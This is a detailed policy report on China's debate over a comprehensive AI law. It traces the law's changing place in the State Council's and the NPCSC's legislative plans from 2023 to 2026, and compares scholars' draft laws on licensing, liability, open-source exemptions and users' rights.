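# Should China pass a comprehensive AI law now? The legislative agenda debate

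## How the AI law entered China's legislative plans in 2023 and 2024

A comprehensive AI law is a national statute that sets general rules for AI across all sectors. The European Union adopted one in 2024, but China still regulates AI through narrower rules. Chinese officials and legal scholars disagree about whether to pass a comprehensive law soon or wait. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft Artificial Intelligence Law on its yearly work plan in June 2023 and again in 2024. It left the bill off the 2025 plan, and in May 2026 it promised to accelerate "comprehensive" AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

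China has not yet passed an AI law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC), which passes most Chinese laws, closed a session on 6 November 2026 by adopting laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, but none on AI. It also ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

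In 2023, several newspapers reported that a draft AI law would reach the legislature within the year, but the State Council had promised much less. People who think the law is overdue often count from that year. To understand the gap between the reports and the promise, readers need to know what kinds of rules China makes and what it means for a bill to appear on a legislative plan.

### The ranks of Chinese rules

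The National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee passes laws, which rank directly below the constitution. The State Council issues administrative regulations, of which more than 600 are in force. Ministries and agencies, alone or jointly, issue departmental rules. Provincial and city legislatures pass local regulations, which bind only in their own territory. Shenzhen made the country's first local regulation on the AI industry, as Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) noted. A lower rule may not contradict a higher one. In the circular that carried its 2025 plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the State Council told reviewers to look especially for local and departmental rules that conflict with higher law.

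A rule's rank also determines how much legal force it has. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry with no higher law or regulation to build on may set only warnings, public criticism and fines up to a ceiling. In 2021 the State Council set that ceiling at 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 US dollars) in most cases, which is very little for a large technology company. A ministry also cannot create a new licensing requirement by departmental rule. When someone sues a government body, judges must decide the case on the basis of laws and regulations, but they only "refer to" departmental rules and may disregard one that conflicts with higher law.

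A statute is free of these limits. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, for example, allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's turnover in the previous year. But the State Council can also do much of what a ministry cannot. Without asking the NPCSC, it can issue administrative regulations that create licences and set larger fines, and courts must apply them. Between 2021 and 2025 it sent 60 bills to the NPCSC and made or revised administrative regulations 165 times, according to figures Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng gave in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. Only a law, however, can define crimes, provide for detention, amend the existing statutes on data, copyright and cybersecurity, or change the basic rules of civil law, including those on who pays when a product does harm. Stiffer fines for AI companies or a licensing scheme therefore do not strictly require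 a comprehensive AI law, but new liability rules do require a law of some kind.

When the State Council listed the AI bill in June 2023, two sets of departmental rules on AI were in force. Rules on recommendation algorithms had applied since March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video) had applied since January 2023. The rules on generative AI services were still in draft and took effect on 15 August 2023, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023).

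### From a ministry's draft to a vote

Most bills begin in a ministry, which writes a draft and consults every other agency whose work it touches. If the draft would divide powers between agencies, create licences, or call for public money or tax breaks, the ministry must also get the consent of the bodies responsible for those matters. The draft then goes to the Ministry of Justice for review. The Ministry of Justice can send back a defective draft, and it is supposed to take deadlocked disputes between agencies to a higher level so that they do not drag on. It can also organise the drafting itself for a project that the Communist Party leadership treats as urgent. The State Council restated all these steps in 2025.

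They matter for AI because many agencies have a stake in it. Seven bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, jointly issued the generative AI rules. A general AI law would have to divide powers among at least as many bodies, and each would have a say before the bill left the government.

Once the State Council approves a bill, it submits the text to the NPCSC. Legislators there review a new law three times "in normal cases" before they vote, and more often if serious questions remain, according to the NPC's website, as cited in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (Feng, 2023). NPC committees, the Supreme People's Court and the Council of Chairpersons, which leads the NPCSC, can also submit bills. An AI law could come from one of these bodies, though the State Council took it up in 2023.

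Even a bill that nobody has abandoned moves slowly through the legislative process. The healthcare security law was on the State Council's 2023 plan as a preparatory item, the lower of two grades. The State Council moved it up to the list for submission in 2025, and the NPCSC gave it a third reading in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The telecommunications law was on the same preparatory list in 2023 and was still a preparatory item in the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026).

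### The plans, and where AI appears in them

Three kinds of legislative plan are relevant to the AI law. The State Council publishes an annual list of the bills it plans to send to the NPCSC and the administrative regulations it plans to make. The NPCSC publishes its own annual list of the bills it expects to review. Once in each five-year term, the NPCSC also adopts a longer-term plan, which needs the approval of the Party's central leadership.

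The NPCSC's current five-year plan came out on 7 September 2023, runs to 2028, and sorts projects by how ready they are. Category I holds 79 bills for which conditions are "relatively ripe" and which should come up for review within the term. Category II holds 51 bills to work on now and submit once conditions ripen. Category III lists about a dozen broad areas that need more study, including data ownership and internet governance, rather than titled bills.

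None of the 130 titled bills is an AI law. The plan mentions AI once, in a closing paragraph of Category I, where the NPCSC undertook to schedule "at the appropriate time" any measures the Party's decisions might require in various fields, including military development and "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The quotations are from the translation by NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows China's legislature.

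That paragraph can be read in two ways. It sits in the top category and lets the NPCSC take up an AI bill at any point before 2028 without changing the plan. But it covers making, amending, repealing and interpreting laws as well as passing decisions, so a few amendments to existing statutes would satisfy it as fully as a comprehensive law. The second reading seems safer. The NPCSC gave a digital economy promotion law a title and a responsible body in Category II, but it did not do the same for an AI law, which the State Council had named three months earlier. Still, the omission is weak evidence against a law because, as NPC Observer points out, these plans are guidelines and the NPCSC adjusts its agenda as it goes.

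### The first listing, June 2023

China planned to legislate on AI before ChatGPT appeared. The State Council's 2017 development plan for AI set the goal of an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, and the legal scholar Li Zonghui told Global Times that the bill grew out of that plan. ChatGPT also had some influence on the timing. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) described the listing as part of an effort to regulate AI-generated content while promoting innovation. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) gave the purpose as a unified approach to regulating AI, and noted that two groups of academics responded with competing drafts of their own.

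The annex to the State Council's 2023 legislative plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, shows most clearly what the State Council committed itself to. It opens with a numbered list of 17 bills that the State Council "plans to submit" (拟提请) to the NPCSC. Each is listed with its drafter, such as the Ministry of Education for the preschool education law. A single unnumbered sentence then lists 34 more bills that the State Council instead "prepares to submit" (预备提请), without naming drafters. The AI law is the twenty-fifth of these, between the radio and television law and the pharmacists law.

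As of June 2023, the government had not publicly said who was drafting the AI law or when it would be finished, and no ministry had publicly taken on the job. None of the other 33 bills had a named drafter either, so the omission is not a sign of special doubt about AI.

Much of the press missed the distinction between scheduled and preparatory bills, which is easy to lose in English. Global Times reported that a draft "will be submitted" for review in 2023. Feng, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, expected a draft to be ready for legislators within the year and counted the AI law among "more than 50 measures up for review". That figure matches the total of the 17 scheduled bills and the 34 preparatory ones. Caixin reported more carefully that the State Council had included "preparing" a draft and that the timeline for review "remains unclear". The government's own English summary,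 State Council (2023), put the number of draft laws proposed for review at 17 and did not mention AI.

A 2023 deadline would have been optimistic even for a bill on the first list. Ten of the 17 bills on that list had reached the NPCSC by the time it settled its 2024 agenda. It scheduled six others for a first review that year and put the last, the social assistance law, among its own preparatory projects. These counts come from comparing the annex with the NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024).

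Roughly half of the 34 preparatory bills moved up within two years. By the spring of 2024, the NPCSC had scheduled seven of them for a first review. Amendments to the accounting and statistics laws had theirs that April, less than a year after the State Council listed them. In 2025, the State Council moved nine more onto its list for submission and kept thirteen as preparatory items, counting renamed bills. A preparatory listing was therefore a real sign of intent, and it was not unreasonable to expect an AI law within a few years. But the listing set no date, and a bill could remain preparatory for a long time.

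The NPCSC did not include the AI law in its own list of preparatory projects for 2023, which it published a week before the State Council's plan. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) lists ten new laws among those projects, including the telecommunications law and a cybercrime law.

### The second listing, May 2024

The State Council released its next plan on 9 May 2024, with 21 bills for submission and 30 administrative regulations to make or revise. The AI law's status was unchanged from the year before, and Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described it as "once again" a preparatory project. Wininger (2024), in *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, likewise reported the draft AI law and a revision of the Trademark Law as "prepared to be submitted", separately from the bills due to go to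 the NPCSC that year. The earlier misreading also reappeared in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), in which the law firm Akin told clients that the State Council "will submit" the draft in 2024.

Bills often stayed at the same grade for a second year, but some moved up. The revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law was on the preparatory list with the AI law in 2023, and the State Council scheduled it for submission in 2024. The Trademark Law revision shared the lower grade with the AI law in 2024 and moved up in 2025. Both bills revised statutes that already had an agency in charge. A new general law on AI had no such starting point, which may partly explain the difference.

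The NPCSC's plan, released a day before the State Council's, again contained no bill titled "Artificial Intelligence Law". It scheduled 39 bills for review and named 23 lower-priority "backup projects", equivalent to the State Council's preparatory items. NPC Observer (2024) says backup projects will most likely pass eventually but are unlikely to come up within the year. AI appeared after these projects, in a clause on subjects for research and drafting, which listed "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" along with cyber governance and the fiscal and tax system. This was a step forward from 2023 because the NPCSC now wanted the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, though it had not said whether the result should be one law or several.

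## Why the bill left the list in 2025 and what the 2026 plans say

The State Council adopted its next legislative plan on 4 May 2025 and published it ten days later. The list of bills no longer included the AI law, which had been a preparatory item in 2023 and 2024. The State Council gave no reason in the plan for removing it.

### The two plans of 2025

The annex to the State Council's plan, which has the same structure as in 2023, lists 16 bills for submission, including a financial law and a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. It also lists 25 preparatory bills, such as a telecommunications law and a revision of the Customs Law. Neither group includes an AI law, and none of the 30 administrative regulations scheduled for the year is about AI.

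AI appears only in the main text, in the last sentence of a paragraph on science, education and culture. There the State Council promised to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作). It gave no bill title, grade or drafter for this work, and outbound investment was the only other subject it treated this way.

The government marked the published plan as abridged, so the AI law's absence is not quite conclusive. But the annex gives a total of 16 bills for submission and lists all 16, so no AI bill was omitted from that group. A preparatory bill could have been cut, but that seems unlikely because the State Council had openly listed the AI law for two years.

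The NPCSC had settled its own plan on 18 April. *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) lists AI among the preparatory items, in a closing clause after 22 titled bills. The clause covers legislative projects on the fiscal and tax system, unlawful conduct online and "the healthy development of AI". The NPCSC asked "the relevant parties" to press ahead with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review "as circumstances warrant" (视情安排审议). According to AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, this echoed the NPCSC's plan from the year before. So only the State Council had changed its position, and its new wording matched a phrase the NPCSC was already using.

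The State Council downgraded the bill in its 2025 plan. It removed the bill's title and grade, and no longer promised to prepare a single statute. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) understates this change by reporting that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder".

But the State Council had not abandoned the subject, and the NPCSC still treated an AI law as an active project. In March 2025, delegates to the full NPC submitted five proposals for such a law. A year later, in an annex to its *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告* (2026), the NPCSC counted those five among the proposals on subjects already in a legislative plan. Bills can also return after leaving a list. The State Council dropped the pharmacists law from its 2025 list too, but the NPCSC made it a preparatory item in 2026.

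### Explanations for the change

None of the available explanations comes from an official, so all are inferences. The one that best fits the wording comes from Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law who led the writing of one of the expert drafts. In essays for *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*, which AI Safety in China summarised, she argued that the approach was "evolving, not stalling". She wrote that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints, and that the new phrase pointed to updating the whole legal system instead of rushing out one statute. Under this approach, legislators could add AI provisions to laws already under revision, such as rules on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law, and agencies could make small, targeted rules. A comprehensive law could follow later.

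Her account explains why the subject stayed in the plan while the title disappeared. It also fits the State Council plan's general instruction to put urgent needs first and to run trials where conditions for legislation are not yet ripe, although that instruction is not specific to AI. Later events only partly support her account. The NPCSC added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but the road traffic revision was still waiting for its first review in the spring of 2026. Zhang also had a stake in the answer, as the lead author of a proposed AI law.

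A second explanation is competition with the United States. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argued that China's leaders loosen control over technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. They felt behind after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the economy was weak and US export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. Singer and Sheehan wrote that China delayed its plans for a comprehensive AI law amid the push for development that followed, but they cited no official statement connecting the delay to that push.

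The race with the United States explains the lack of a draft in 2023 and 2024 better than it explains the bill's removal in 2025. Singer and Sheehan date the catch-up period from late 2022 to early 2025, and the State Council listed the AI law twice during it. It dropped the bill only in May 2025, four months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, on their account, restored the leadership's confidence. By their own pattern, that confidence should have made a law more likely. They add that the economy was still weak, with venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups down by nearly half in early 2025, and this may have kept the government cautious.

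For the same reason, disagreement over the law's design is a weak explanation for the bill's removal. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a set of short essays by eight legal scholars, reported in its editors' introduction that most academics by then wanted faster AI legislation, but that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still in considerable dispute. Such disputes would slow drafting, but scholars were already having them when the State Council listed the bill for the second time.

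Two more explanations have little evidence beyond timing. One is "AI Plus", a government campaign to spread AI through traditional industries, which the leadership announced at its economic conference in December 2024. A government that wants companies to adopt AI quickly might well put off a general law that could burden them. Singer and Sheehan describe the campaign but do not connect it to the bill.

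The other explanation is caution after the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, after the bill was listed for the second time and before it was removed. The closest official remark to this explanation came from Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPCSC, who told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a problem for the whole world and needed to balance regulation and protection. He did not mention the EU in the reported remarks.

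Regulators gave a similar reason for holding back on a law for the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft. They told the NPC delegates who proposed it that there was "not yet mature experience" abroad to learn from, and that they preferred to make narrower rules where the need was urgent, according to Changhao (2026), in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. Ministers often mention AI and the low-altitude economy together, so they may think about the two in similar ways, but the regulators were not talking about AI.

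### From "research" to "accelerate" in 2026

On 9 March 2026, NPCSC chairman Zhao Leji gave his annual report to the full NPC and named 32 laws that the NPCSC intended to make or revise that year. On AI, he promised only to "strengthen legislative research in AI and other fields", according to the version of the report given to delegates.

Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong said that China would accelerate research on legislation for AI and the low-altitude economy. She also promised regulations on airspace management within the year, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). She gave no such timeline for an AI law, which is notable because her ministry reviews government bills. In April, Wang Hongyu, a senior legislative official, signalled what MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* called a "tailored approach".

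The State Council and the NPCSC published their 2026 plans on 11 May. The State Council promised to improve AI governance and to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (translated by Sun, 2026, in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*). It also promised faster work on narrower legislation covering data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and the main uses of AI. The word "comprehensive" (综合性) was new. In 2025 the State Council had promised only "legislative work", which could have meant any mixture of rules.

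However, the State Council did not restore the bill's old grade. In MLex's summary of the plan, the State Council "will" submit an amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law and is "preparing to submit" a law on cybercrime. These phrases match the two grades used in earlier years, but the AI passage uses neither. The official English summary of the two plans, Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), did not mention AI.

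The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan schedules 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review, and an AI law is not among them. AI again appears in the clause after the preparatory bills listed by title, with the same request for research and drafting and the same promise of review "as circumstances warrant". The committee changed only the other topics in that clause. It narrowed unlawful conduct online to online violence and added the protection and promotion of agriculture, which one of the NPC's committees had promised to push for. Changhao noted that the committees' reports for 2025 offered no meaningful update on the AI law.

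Subjects named in that clause appear less likely to advance than bills listed by title as preparatory. Of the 22 titled preparatory bills in the NPCSC's 2025 plan, 11 had moved up to its review lists by 2026, but none of the three subjects in the clause had.

The table sets the two bodies' entries side by side.

| Year | State Council: wording on AI | State Council: rank | NPCSC: wording on AI | NPCSC: rank |
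|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" | Preparatory item | No AI law among its preparatory bills | None |
| 2024 | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" | Preparatory item | Research and drafting on "the healthy development of AI" | Subject area, listed after the preparatory bills |
| 2025 | "Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" | No grade | Research and drafting on "the healthy development of AI"; review "as circumstances warrant" | Subject area under the preparatory heading |
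| 2026 | "Accelerate comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development | No grade in the wording | Same as 2025 | Same as 2025 |

Officials repeated the State Council's promise in varying words through the rest of the year. On 27 May, Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng said the government would "speed up researching and advancing" (加快研究推进) comprehensive AI legislation, according to Huanqiu. His wording restored the reference to research, which made a finished bill sound a little further off.

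The strongest statement came from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the commission would speed up the legislative process for the "AI law" (人工智能法), according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). The State Council had dropped that title from its list the year before. However, the article is a short news item that paraphrases Jiang, so the wording may be the reporter's.

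On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's high-technology department, spoke of accelerating "basic, comprehensive" legislation that would be the main framework for China's AI rules. Wang said the government would also systematically sum up its experience of governing AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). If officials still have to finish that review before they can settle a text, work on the law is at an early stage.

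It may matter that the NDRC is making these statements. Singer and Sheehan describe how it became a coordinator of AI policy, weighing economic growth against control and challenging the internet regulator's dominance. If the NDRC wrote the bill, the text might do more to promote the industry. But the government has not publicly named a drafter.

### How much "accelerate" commits anyone to

The State Council set no deadline for the AI legislation. Even bills it plans to submit in a given year are often late. Of the 16 it planned to submit in 2025, 11 had reached the NPCSC by March 2026, going by the annex and Zhao's report. The other five included the road traffic revision, which the State Council had to schedule again.

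The government had used the same word before. AI Safety in China reported that a national security white paper, issued on 12 May 2025, called for accelerating AI-related legislation. Two days later, the government published the plan without the AI law, and in March 2026 Zhao and He were still talking about research.

"Comprehensive legislation" also doesn't have to mean a law passed by the NPCSC. The Chinese word for legislation (立法) covers the State Council's administrative regulations too, and a broad regulation on AI would arguably fulfill the promise. But Jiang's mention of an "AI law" and Wang's use of "basic" suggest that the NDRC has a statute in mind. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, read the May plans cautiously, telling *Legal Daily* (2026) in July that China would legislate field by field first and pass a unified law when conditions were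 ripe.

The 2026 promise is therefore stronger than the 2025 one, because the State Council now says what kind of legislation it wants, but weaker than the 2023 and 2024 listings, which named a bill and gave it a grade. The NPCSC, which would have to pass the law, has made no new promise.

Once a draft exists, the process can be fairly quick. The law on Antarctic activities was a preparatory item in the NPCSC's April 2025 plan. It had its first review that December and passed eleven months later. An AI bill that had its first review in December 2026 and moved at the same pace would pass in late 2027.

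No official draft of an AI law is publicly known, however. Wang announced neither a text nor a date on 3 November, and the NPCSC passed no AI law at the session that ended on 6 November, according to Xinhua. The NPCSC met in December last year, so a first review before the end of 2026 is possible, but none of these officials has promised one.

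## The draft laws written by scholars and the case for one statute

China has no official draft of an AI law, so the fullest guides to what one might contain are proposals by legal scholars, which have no official standing. A group led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the Model Law in August 2023 and has revised it several times. Another group issued the Scholars' Draft in March 2024, and Zhejiang University released its own draft on 24 September 2026.

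### Why scholars' drafts matter

After the Chinese government announces plans for a law, one or more groups of scholars may write a proposal, and parts of it can reappear in the official text, as Webster and Zhou explained in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum of comments on the Model Law. But sometimes little of a scholarly draft survives. A government office asked a team of scholars to work on personal information protection, and they finished a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

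The AI drafts have some links to the government too. The drafters of the Model Law's second version included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The Zhejiang team exchanged views with ministries while also working on two draft regulations for Hangzhou, Red Star News reported in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Officials have therefore probably heard the drafters' ideas, but they may not agree with them. The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft also differ on whether China should create a new AI regulator, so at most one of them can reflect official thinking on that point.

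### The Model Law and its negative list

Zhou Hui, deputy director of the CASS research office for cyber and information law, led the team behind the Model Law. Version 1.0, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), has 73 articles. It would create a National AI Office to both promote and regulate AI. Its main regulatory tool is a "negative list", an idea from Chinese investment policy, where the list names the sectors with special restrictions and leaves the others open. Under the Model Law, AI products and services on the list need a licence, and all others need only registration.

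The National AI Office would draw up the list and publish it at least six months before the law took effect. It would choose what to list by weighing how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm attacks, tampering or misuse would cause. A company would need a licence before starting research and development on a listed product. To get one, it would have to be a legal entity established in mainland China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that it had qualified staff, quality and data-security systems, and emergency plans. The office would check the application within ten working days and normally decide within 45 days, which it could extend by ten. The licence would cover a fixed period and scope. If a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changed the risk, the company would have to apply again.

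A company could launch an unlisted product without asking permission. It would then have ten working days to register, giving the regulator details such as the product's uses, its types of algorithm and a safety self-assessment.

Version 1.0 imposed this registration duty on every provider, however small. The team issued a minor update the next month, according to Akin's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Its later and fuller revision, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), requires registration only for services with more than a certain number of users and exempts companies that only do research and development. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, the essay collection of May 2024, Zhou Hui explained the change as a way to control the main risks while cutting the cost of reviews and licences. His team had also avoided sorting all AI into risk grades, because unclear grades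 would make it harder for companies to plan.

The negative list has the same weakness, because version 1.0 did not specify what would be on it. In the 2023 forum, the commentator Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology. The test for listing is also rather narrow, because it depends on what would happen if someone attacked or misused a system. It does not clearly cover a system that does harm while working as intended, such as a biased hiring tool.

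*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, keeps the negative list and adds protection for whistleblowers, tax incentives for small companies, and a "safe harbour" that limits the liability of generative AI providers. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reports that an updated proposal from April 2025, apparently the same version, also has rules on when developers may use copyrighted material to train open-source models.

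### The Scholars' Draft

Zhang Linghan wrote the Scholars' Draft with six co-authors, five of them from other universities. The sixth, Cheng Ying, works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would have existing ministries each supervise AI in their own fields, under a national coordination mechanism, without creating a new regulator.

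The Scholars' Draft has no negative list either, and a company would need a licence only if some other law or regulation required it. The heaviest duties fall on "critical AI", which has three main types:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models (large models that can serve as the basis for many products) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use.

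Zhang and colleagues did not set that level. Developers and providers of critical AI would need a dedicated safety department and a named person in charge. They would also have to assess the risks at least once a year, disclose them to users and keep an emergency plan.

The Scholars' Draft and version 1.0 of the Model Law are close on fines and support for industry, but they differ on liability and open-source AI. The table compares the two drafts.

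| | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for serious violations | 50 million yuan (about 7 million US dollars) or 4% of the previous year's revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Liability for harm | Developers and providers that breach their duties must pay unless they prove they were not at fault | Ordinary providers must pay if they breached their duties; providers of critical AI must pay unless they prove they were not at fault |
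| Free, open-source AI | No exemption | Exempt from the whole law |
| Copyrighted training data | No specific rule | Developers may use it without permission or payment under certain conditions, but must credit the source |
| Support for industry | Public computing power, shared data, investment funds, priority in government purchasing | Much the same, plus tax credits and encouragement of AI insurance |

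The open-source exemption could leave a large gap. Han Xuzhi, a co-author, argued in the 2024 essays that people who release a model openly cannot effectively control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage open-source development. But the exemption has no upper limit, so on a plain reading, a developer could train a model powerful enough to count as critical AI, release it free of charge as open source, and have no duties under the law.

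### One developer under both drafts

Imagine a Shanghai company that plans to train a powerful general-purpose model and sell access to it through an app.

Under Model Law 1.0, the company's duties depend on whether such models are on the negative list. If they are, it needs a licence before training begins. During development it must evaluate the model's safety, keep technical documentation, and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the work. Before release it must test the model's security and complete any ethics review that national rules require. Its licence must also cover offering the service to the public, and staff must be able to take control of the model while it runs. If the model might affect national security, it must also pass a security review. A company that upgrades its model every few months might have to apply for new licences repeatedly.

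If general-purpose models are not on the list, the company still needs the testing and the independent body, but it can launch without a licence and register afterwards.

Under the Scholars' Draft, the company needs no licence unless another law requires one. Before release, it must assess the model's risk of bias and of harm to the public or individuals, and check that its safeguards are adequate. It can do this itself, and it only has to keep the report for three years. Because the model is general-purpose, the company must also use "value alignment" (methods for making AI act in line with human values), test the model's safety regularly and report the results to regulators, but the draft does not require it to report before release. If regulators classify the model as critical AI, the company must register it within seven working days of being notified, and by then the model could already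 be on the market.

So a regulator could block the release in advance only if the model were on the Model Law's negative list or needed a licence or security review under other rules. Neither group of scholars specified which dangerous capabilities should stop a release.

### Zhejiang University's draft

The Zhejiang draft has 99 articles, cut from 174 over nearly half a year. Four law and legislation institutes sponsored it, and the team visited more than 20 companies. Red Star News described the grading system in some detail but did not report which body would regulate AI or how large the fines would be.

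Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's Digital Rule of Law Institute, told the newspaper that the danger comes more from a mismatch between a system and its task than from a powerful machine. The draft therefore grades a system's capability, its "cognitive maturity" and the impact of its task. Capability has four levels, ranging from systems that assist people to systems that act on their own. Cognitive maturity, which includes accuracy, the ability to detect unusual inputs and how easily a human can take over, also has four. Impact has three levels, and any task involving health, personal freedom, jobs or the courts counts as high-impact by default. The draft also bans some uses outright.

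Sun gave the example of AI that reads medical scans. It can analyse many images quickly, but it reasons poorly about some rare and difficult diseases, so doctors should not hand those cases over to it entirely. A system that does badly at a hard task could still do an easier one.

This approach describes risk more precisely than a single list of dangerous products, but it may be hard to apply. The levels allow 48 combinations, and the draft requires companies to assess each version, use and setting, and to reassess when the system or the task changes. General-purpose models would be especially hard to assess because their makers cannot know every task in advance. Sun acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the results should affect liability.

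### The case for a law now, and the objections

The argument from legal authority is the least controversial. Zhou Hui wrote in the 2024 essays that the existing AI rules rank too low to have broad coverage or strong enforcement. The 50-million-yuan fine in both early drafts is 500 times the usual ceiling for a departmental rule. Even Zhi Zhenfeng, who prefers to wait before passing a unified law, told *Legal Daily* in July 2026 that the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment should eventually move to a higher rank. An administrative regulation could also give them that rank, so the need for stronger rules does not establish a need for a comprehensive law.

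Zhou Hui also wants a single regulator, to prevent many agencies from claiming authority over the same thing, a problem Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing the water". Mingli Shi pointed out in the forum that the Personal Information Protection Law gave the internet regulator a coordinating role, yet several agencies still supervise privacy. A National AI Office would have the same problem unless the law gave it real powers and took some away from existing agencies. Those agencies could use their say over the bill to resist this.

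Supporters of a law disagree on this point. Zhang's group would keep the existing ministries. In *人工智能立法* (2024), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei listed the lack of a clear regulator as one of five flaws in China's approach, but recommended that central and local authorities share the work with other participants.

Companies might benefit most from no longer having to duplicate paperwork. Cheng Ying reported in the essays that companies commonly struggle to distinguish large-model evaluations from ethics reviews, and she called for a unified system. Wang Yi argued in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that China's scattered provisions leave some gaps and regulate other matters twice, and that a dedicated AI law should combine them.

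But a new law can add to the paperwork. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who contributed to the forum, noted that parts of the Model Law overlapped with data protection law and could make compliance harder. Version 1.0 keeps the safety assessments and ethics reviews that other rules require, and adds registration and an audit every two years. A comprehensive law would reduce duplication only if it merged or repealed existing requirements. The Zhejiang team may have paid more attention to this problem. Scholars told Caixin that the team's draft responds to complaints about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small companies (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*, 2026).

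Wang Jun, one of the Model Law's authors, gave another reason to expect a law to help business: "Clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment," she said, in remarks Johanna Costigan quoted in the forum. Wang thought consumers' distrust of AI was holding the industry back. But the obligations in the drafts are not yet clear, because regulators would decide what goes on the negative list and set the threshold for critical foundation models.

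The courts have provided some certainty without an AI law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained in CCTV News's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"* (2026) that companies are liable only if they are at fault, and that the opinion shields open-source developers. If a car with driver assistance crashes, the driver, manufacturer and seller share liability according to their responsibility. This weakens the case for a statute but does not eliminate it. Under China's Civil Code, courts can presume fault only where a law provides for it, so a statute would be needed to make some AI companies prove that they were not at fault, as the two early drafts propose.

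The Scholars' Draft makes the strongest case for users' rights and has a whole chapter on them. Users could demand an explanation of an AI decision that significantly affects them, refuse a decision made by AI alone, and ask for a human to help remake it. Employers could not dismiss workers solely on the basis of AI. Zhang wrote in the 2024 essays that innovation should never come at the expense of individual rights.

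But the Personal Information Protection Law already grants some of these rights. It lets people ask for an explanation of important automated decisions and refuse those made by machines alone, though in 2023 Dorwart knew of no case where its provisions on automated decisions had been enforced. Adding similar rights to another law would achieve little if nobody enforced them. A new law could even weaken some protections if it adopted Zhou Hui's suggestion to reduce developers' duties to protect personal information while they build foundation models.

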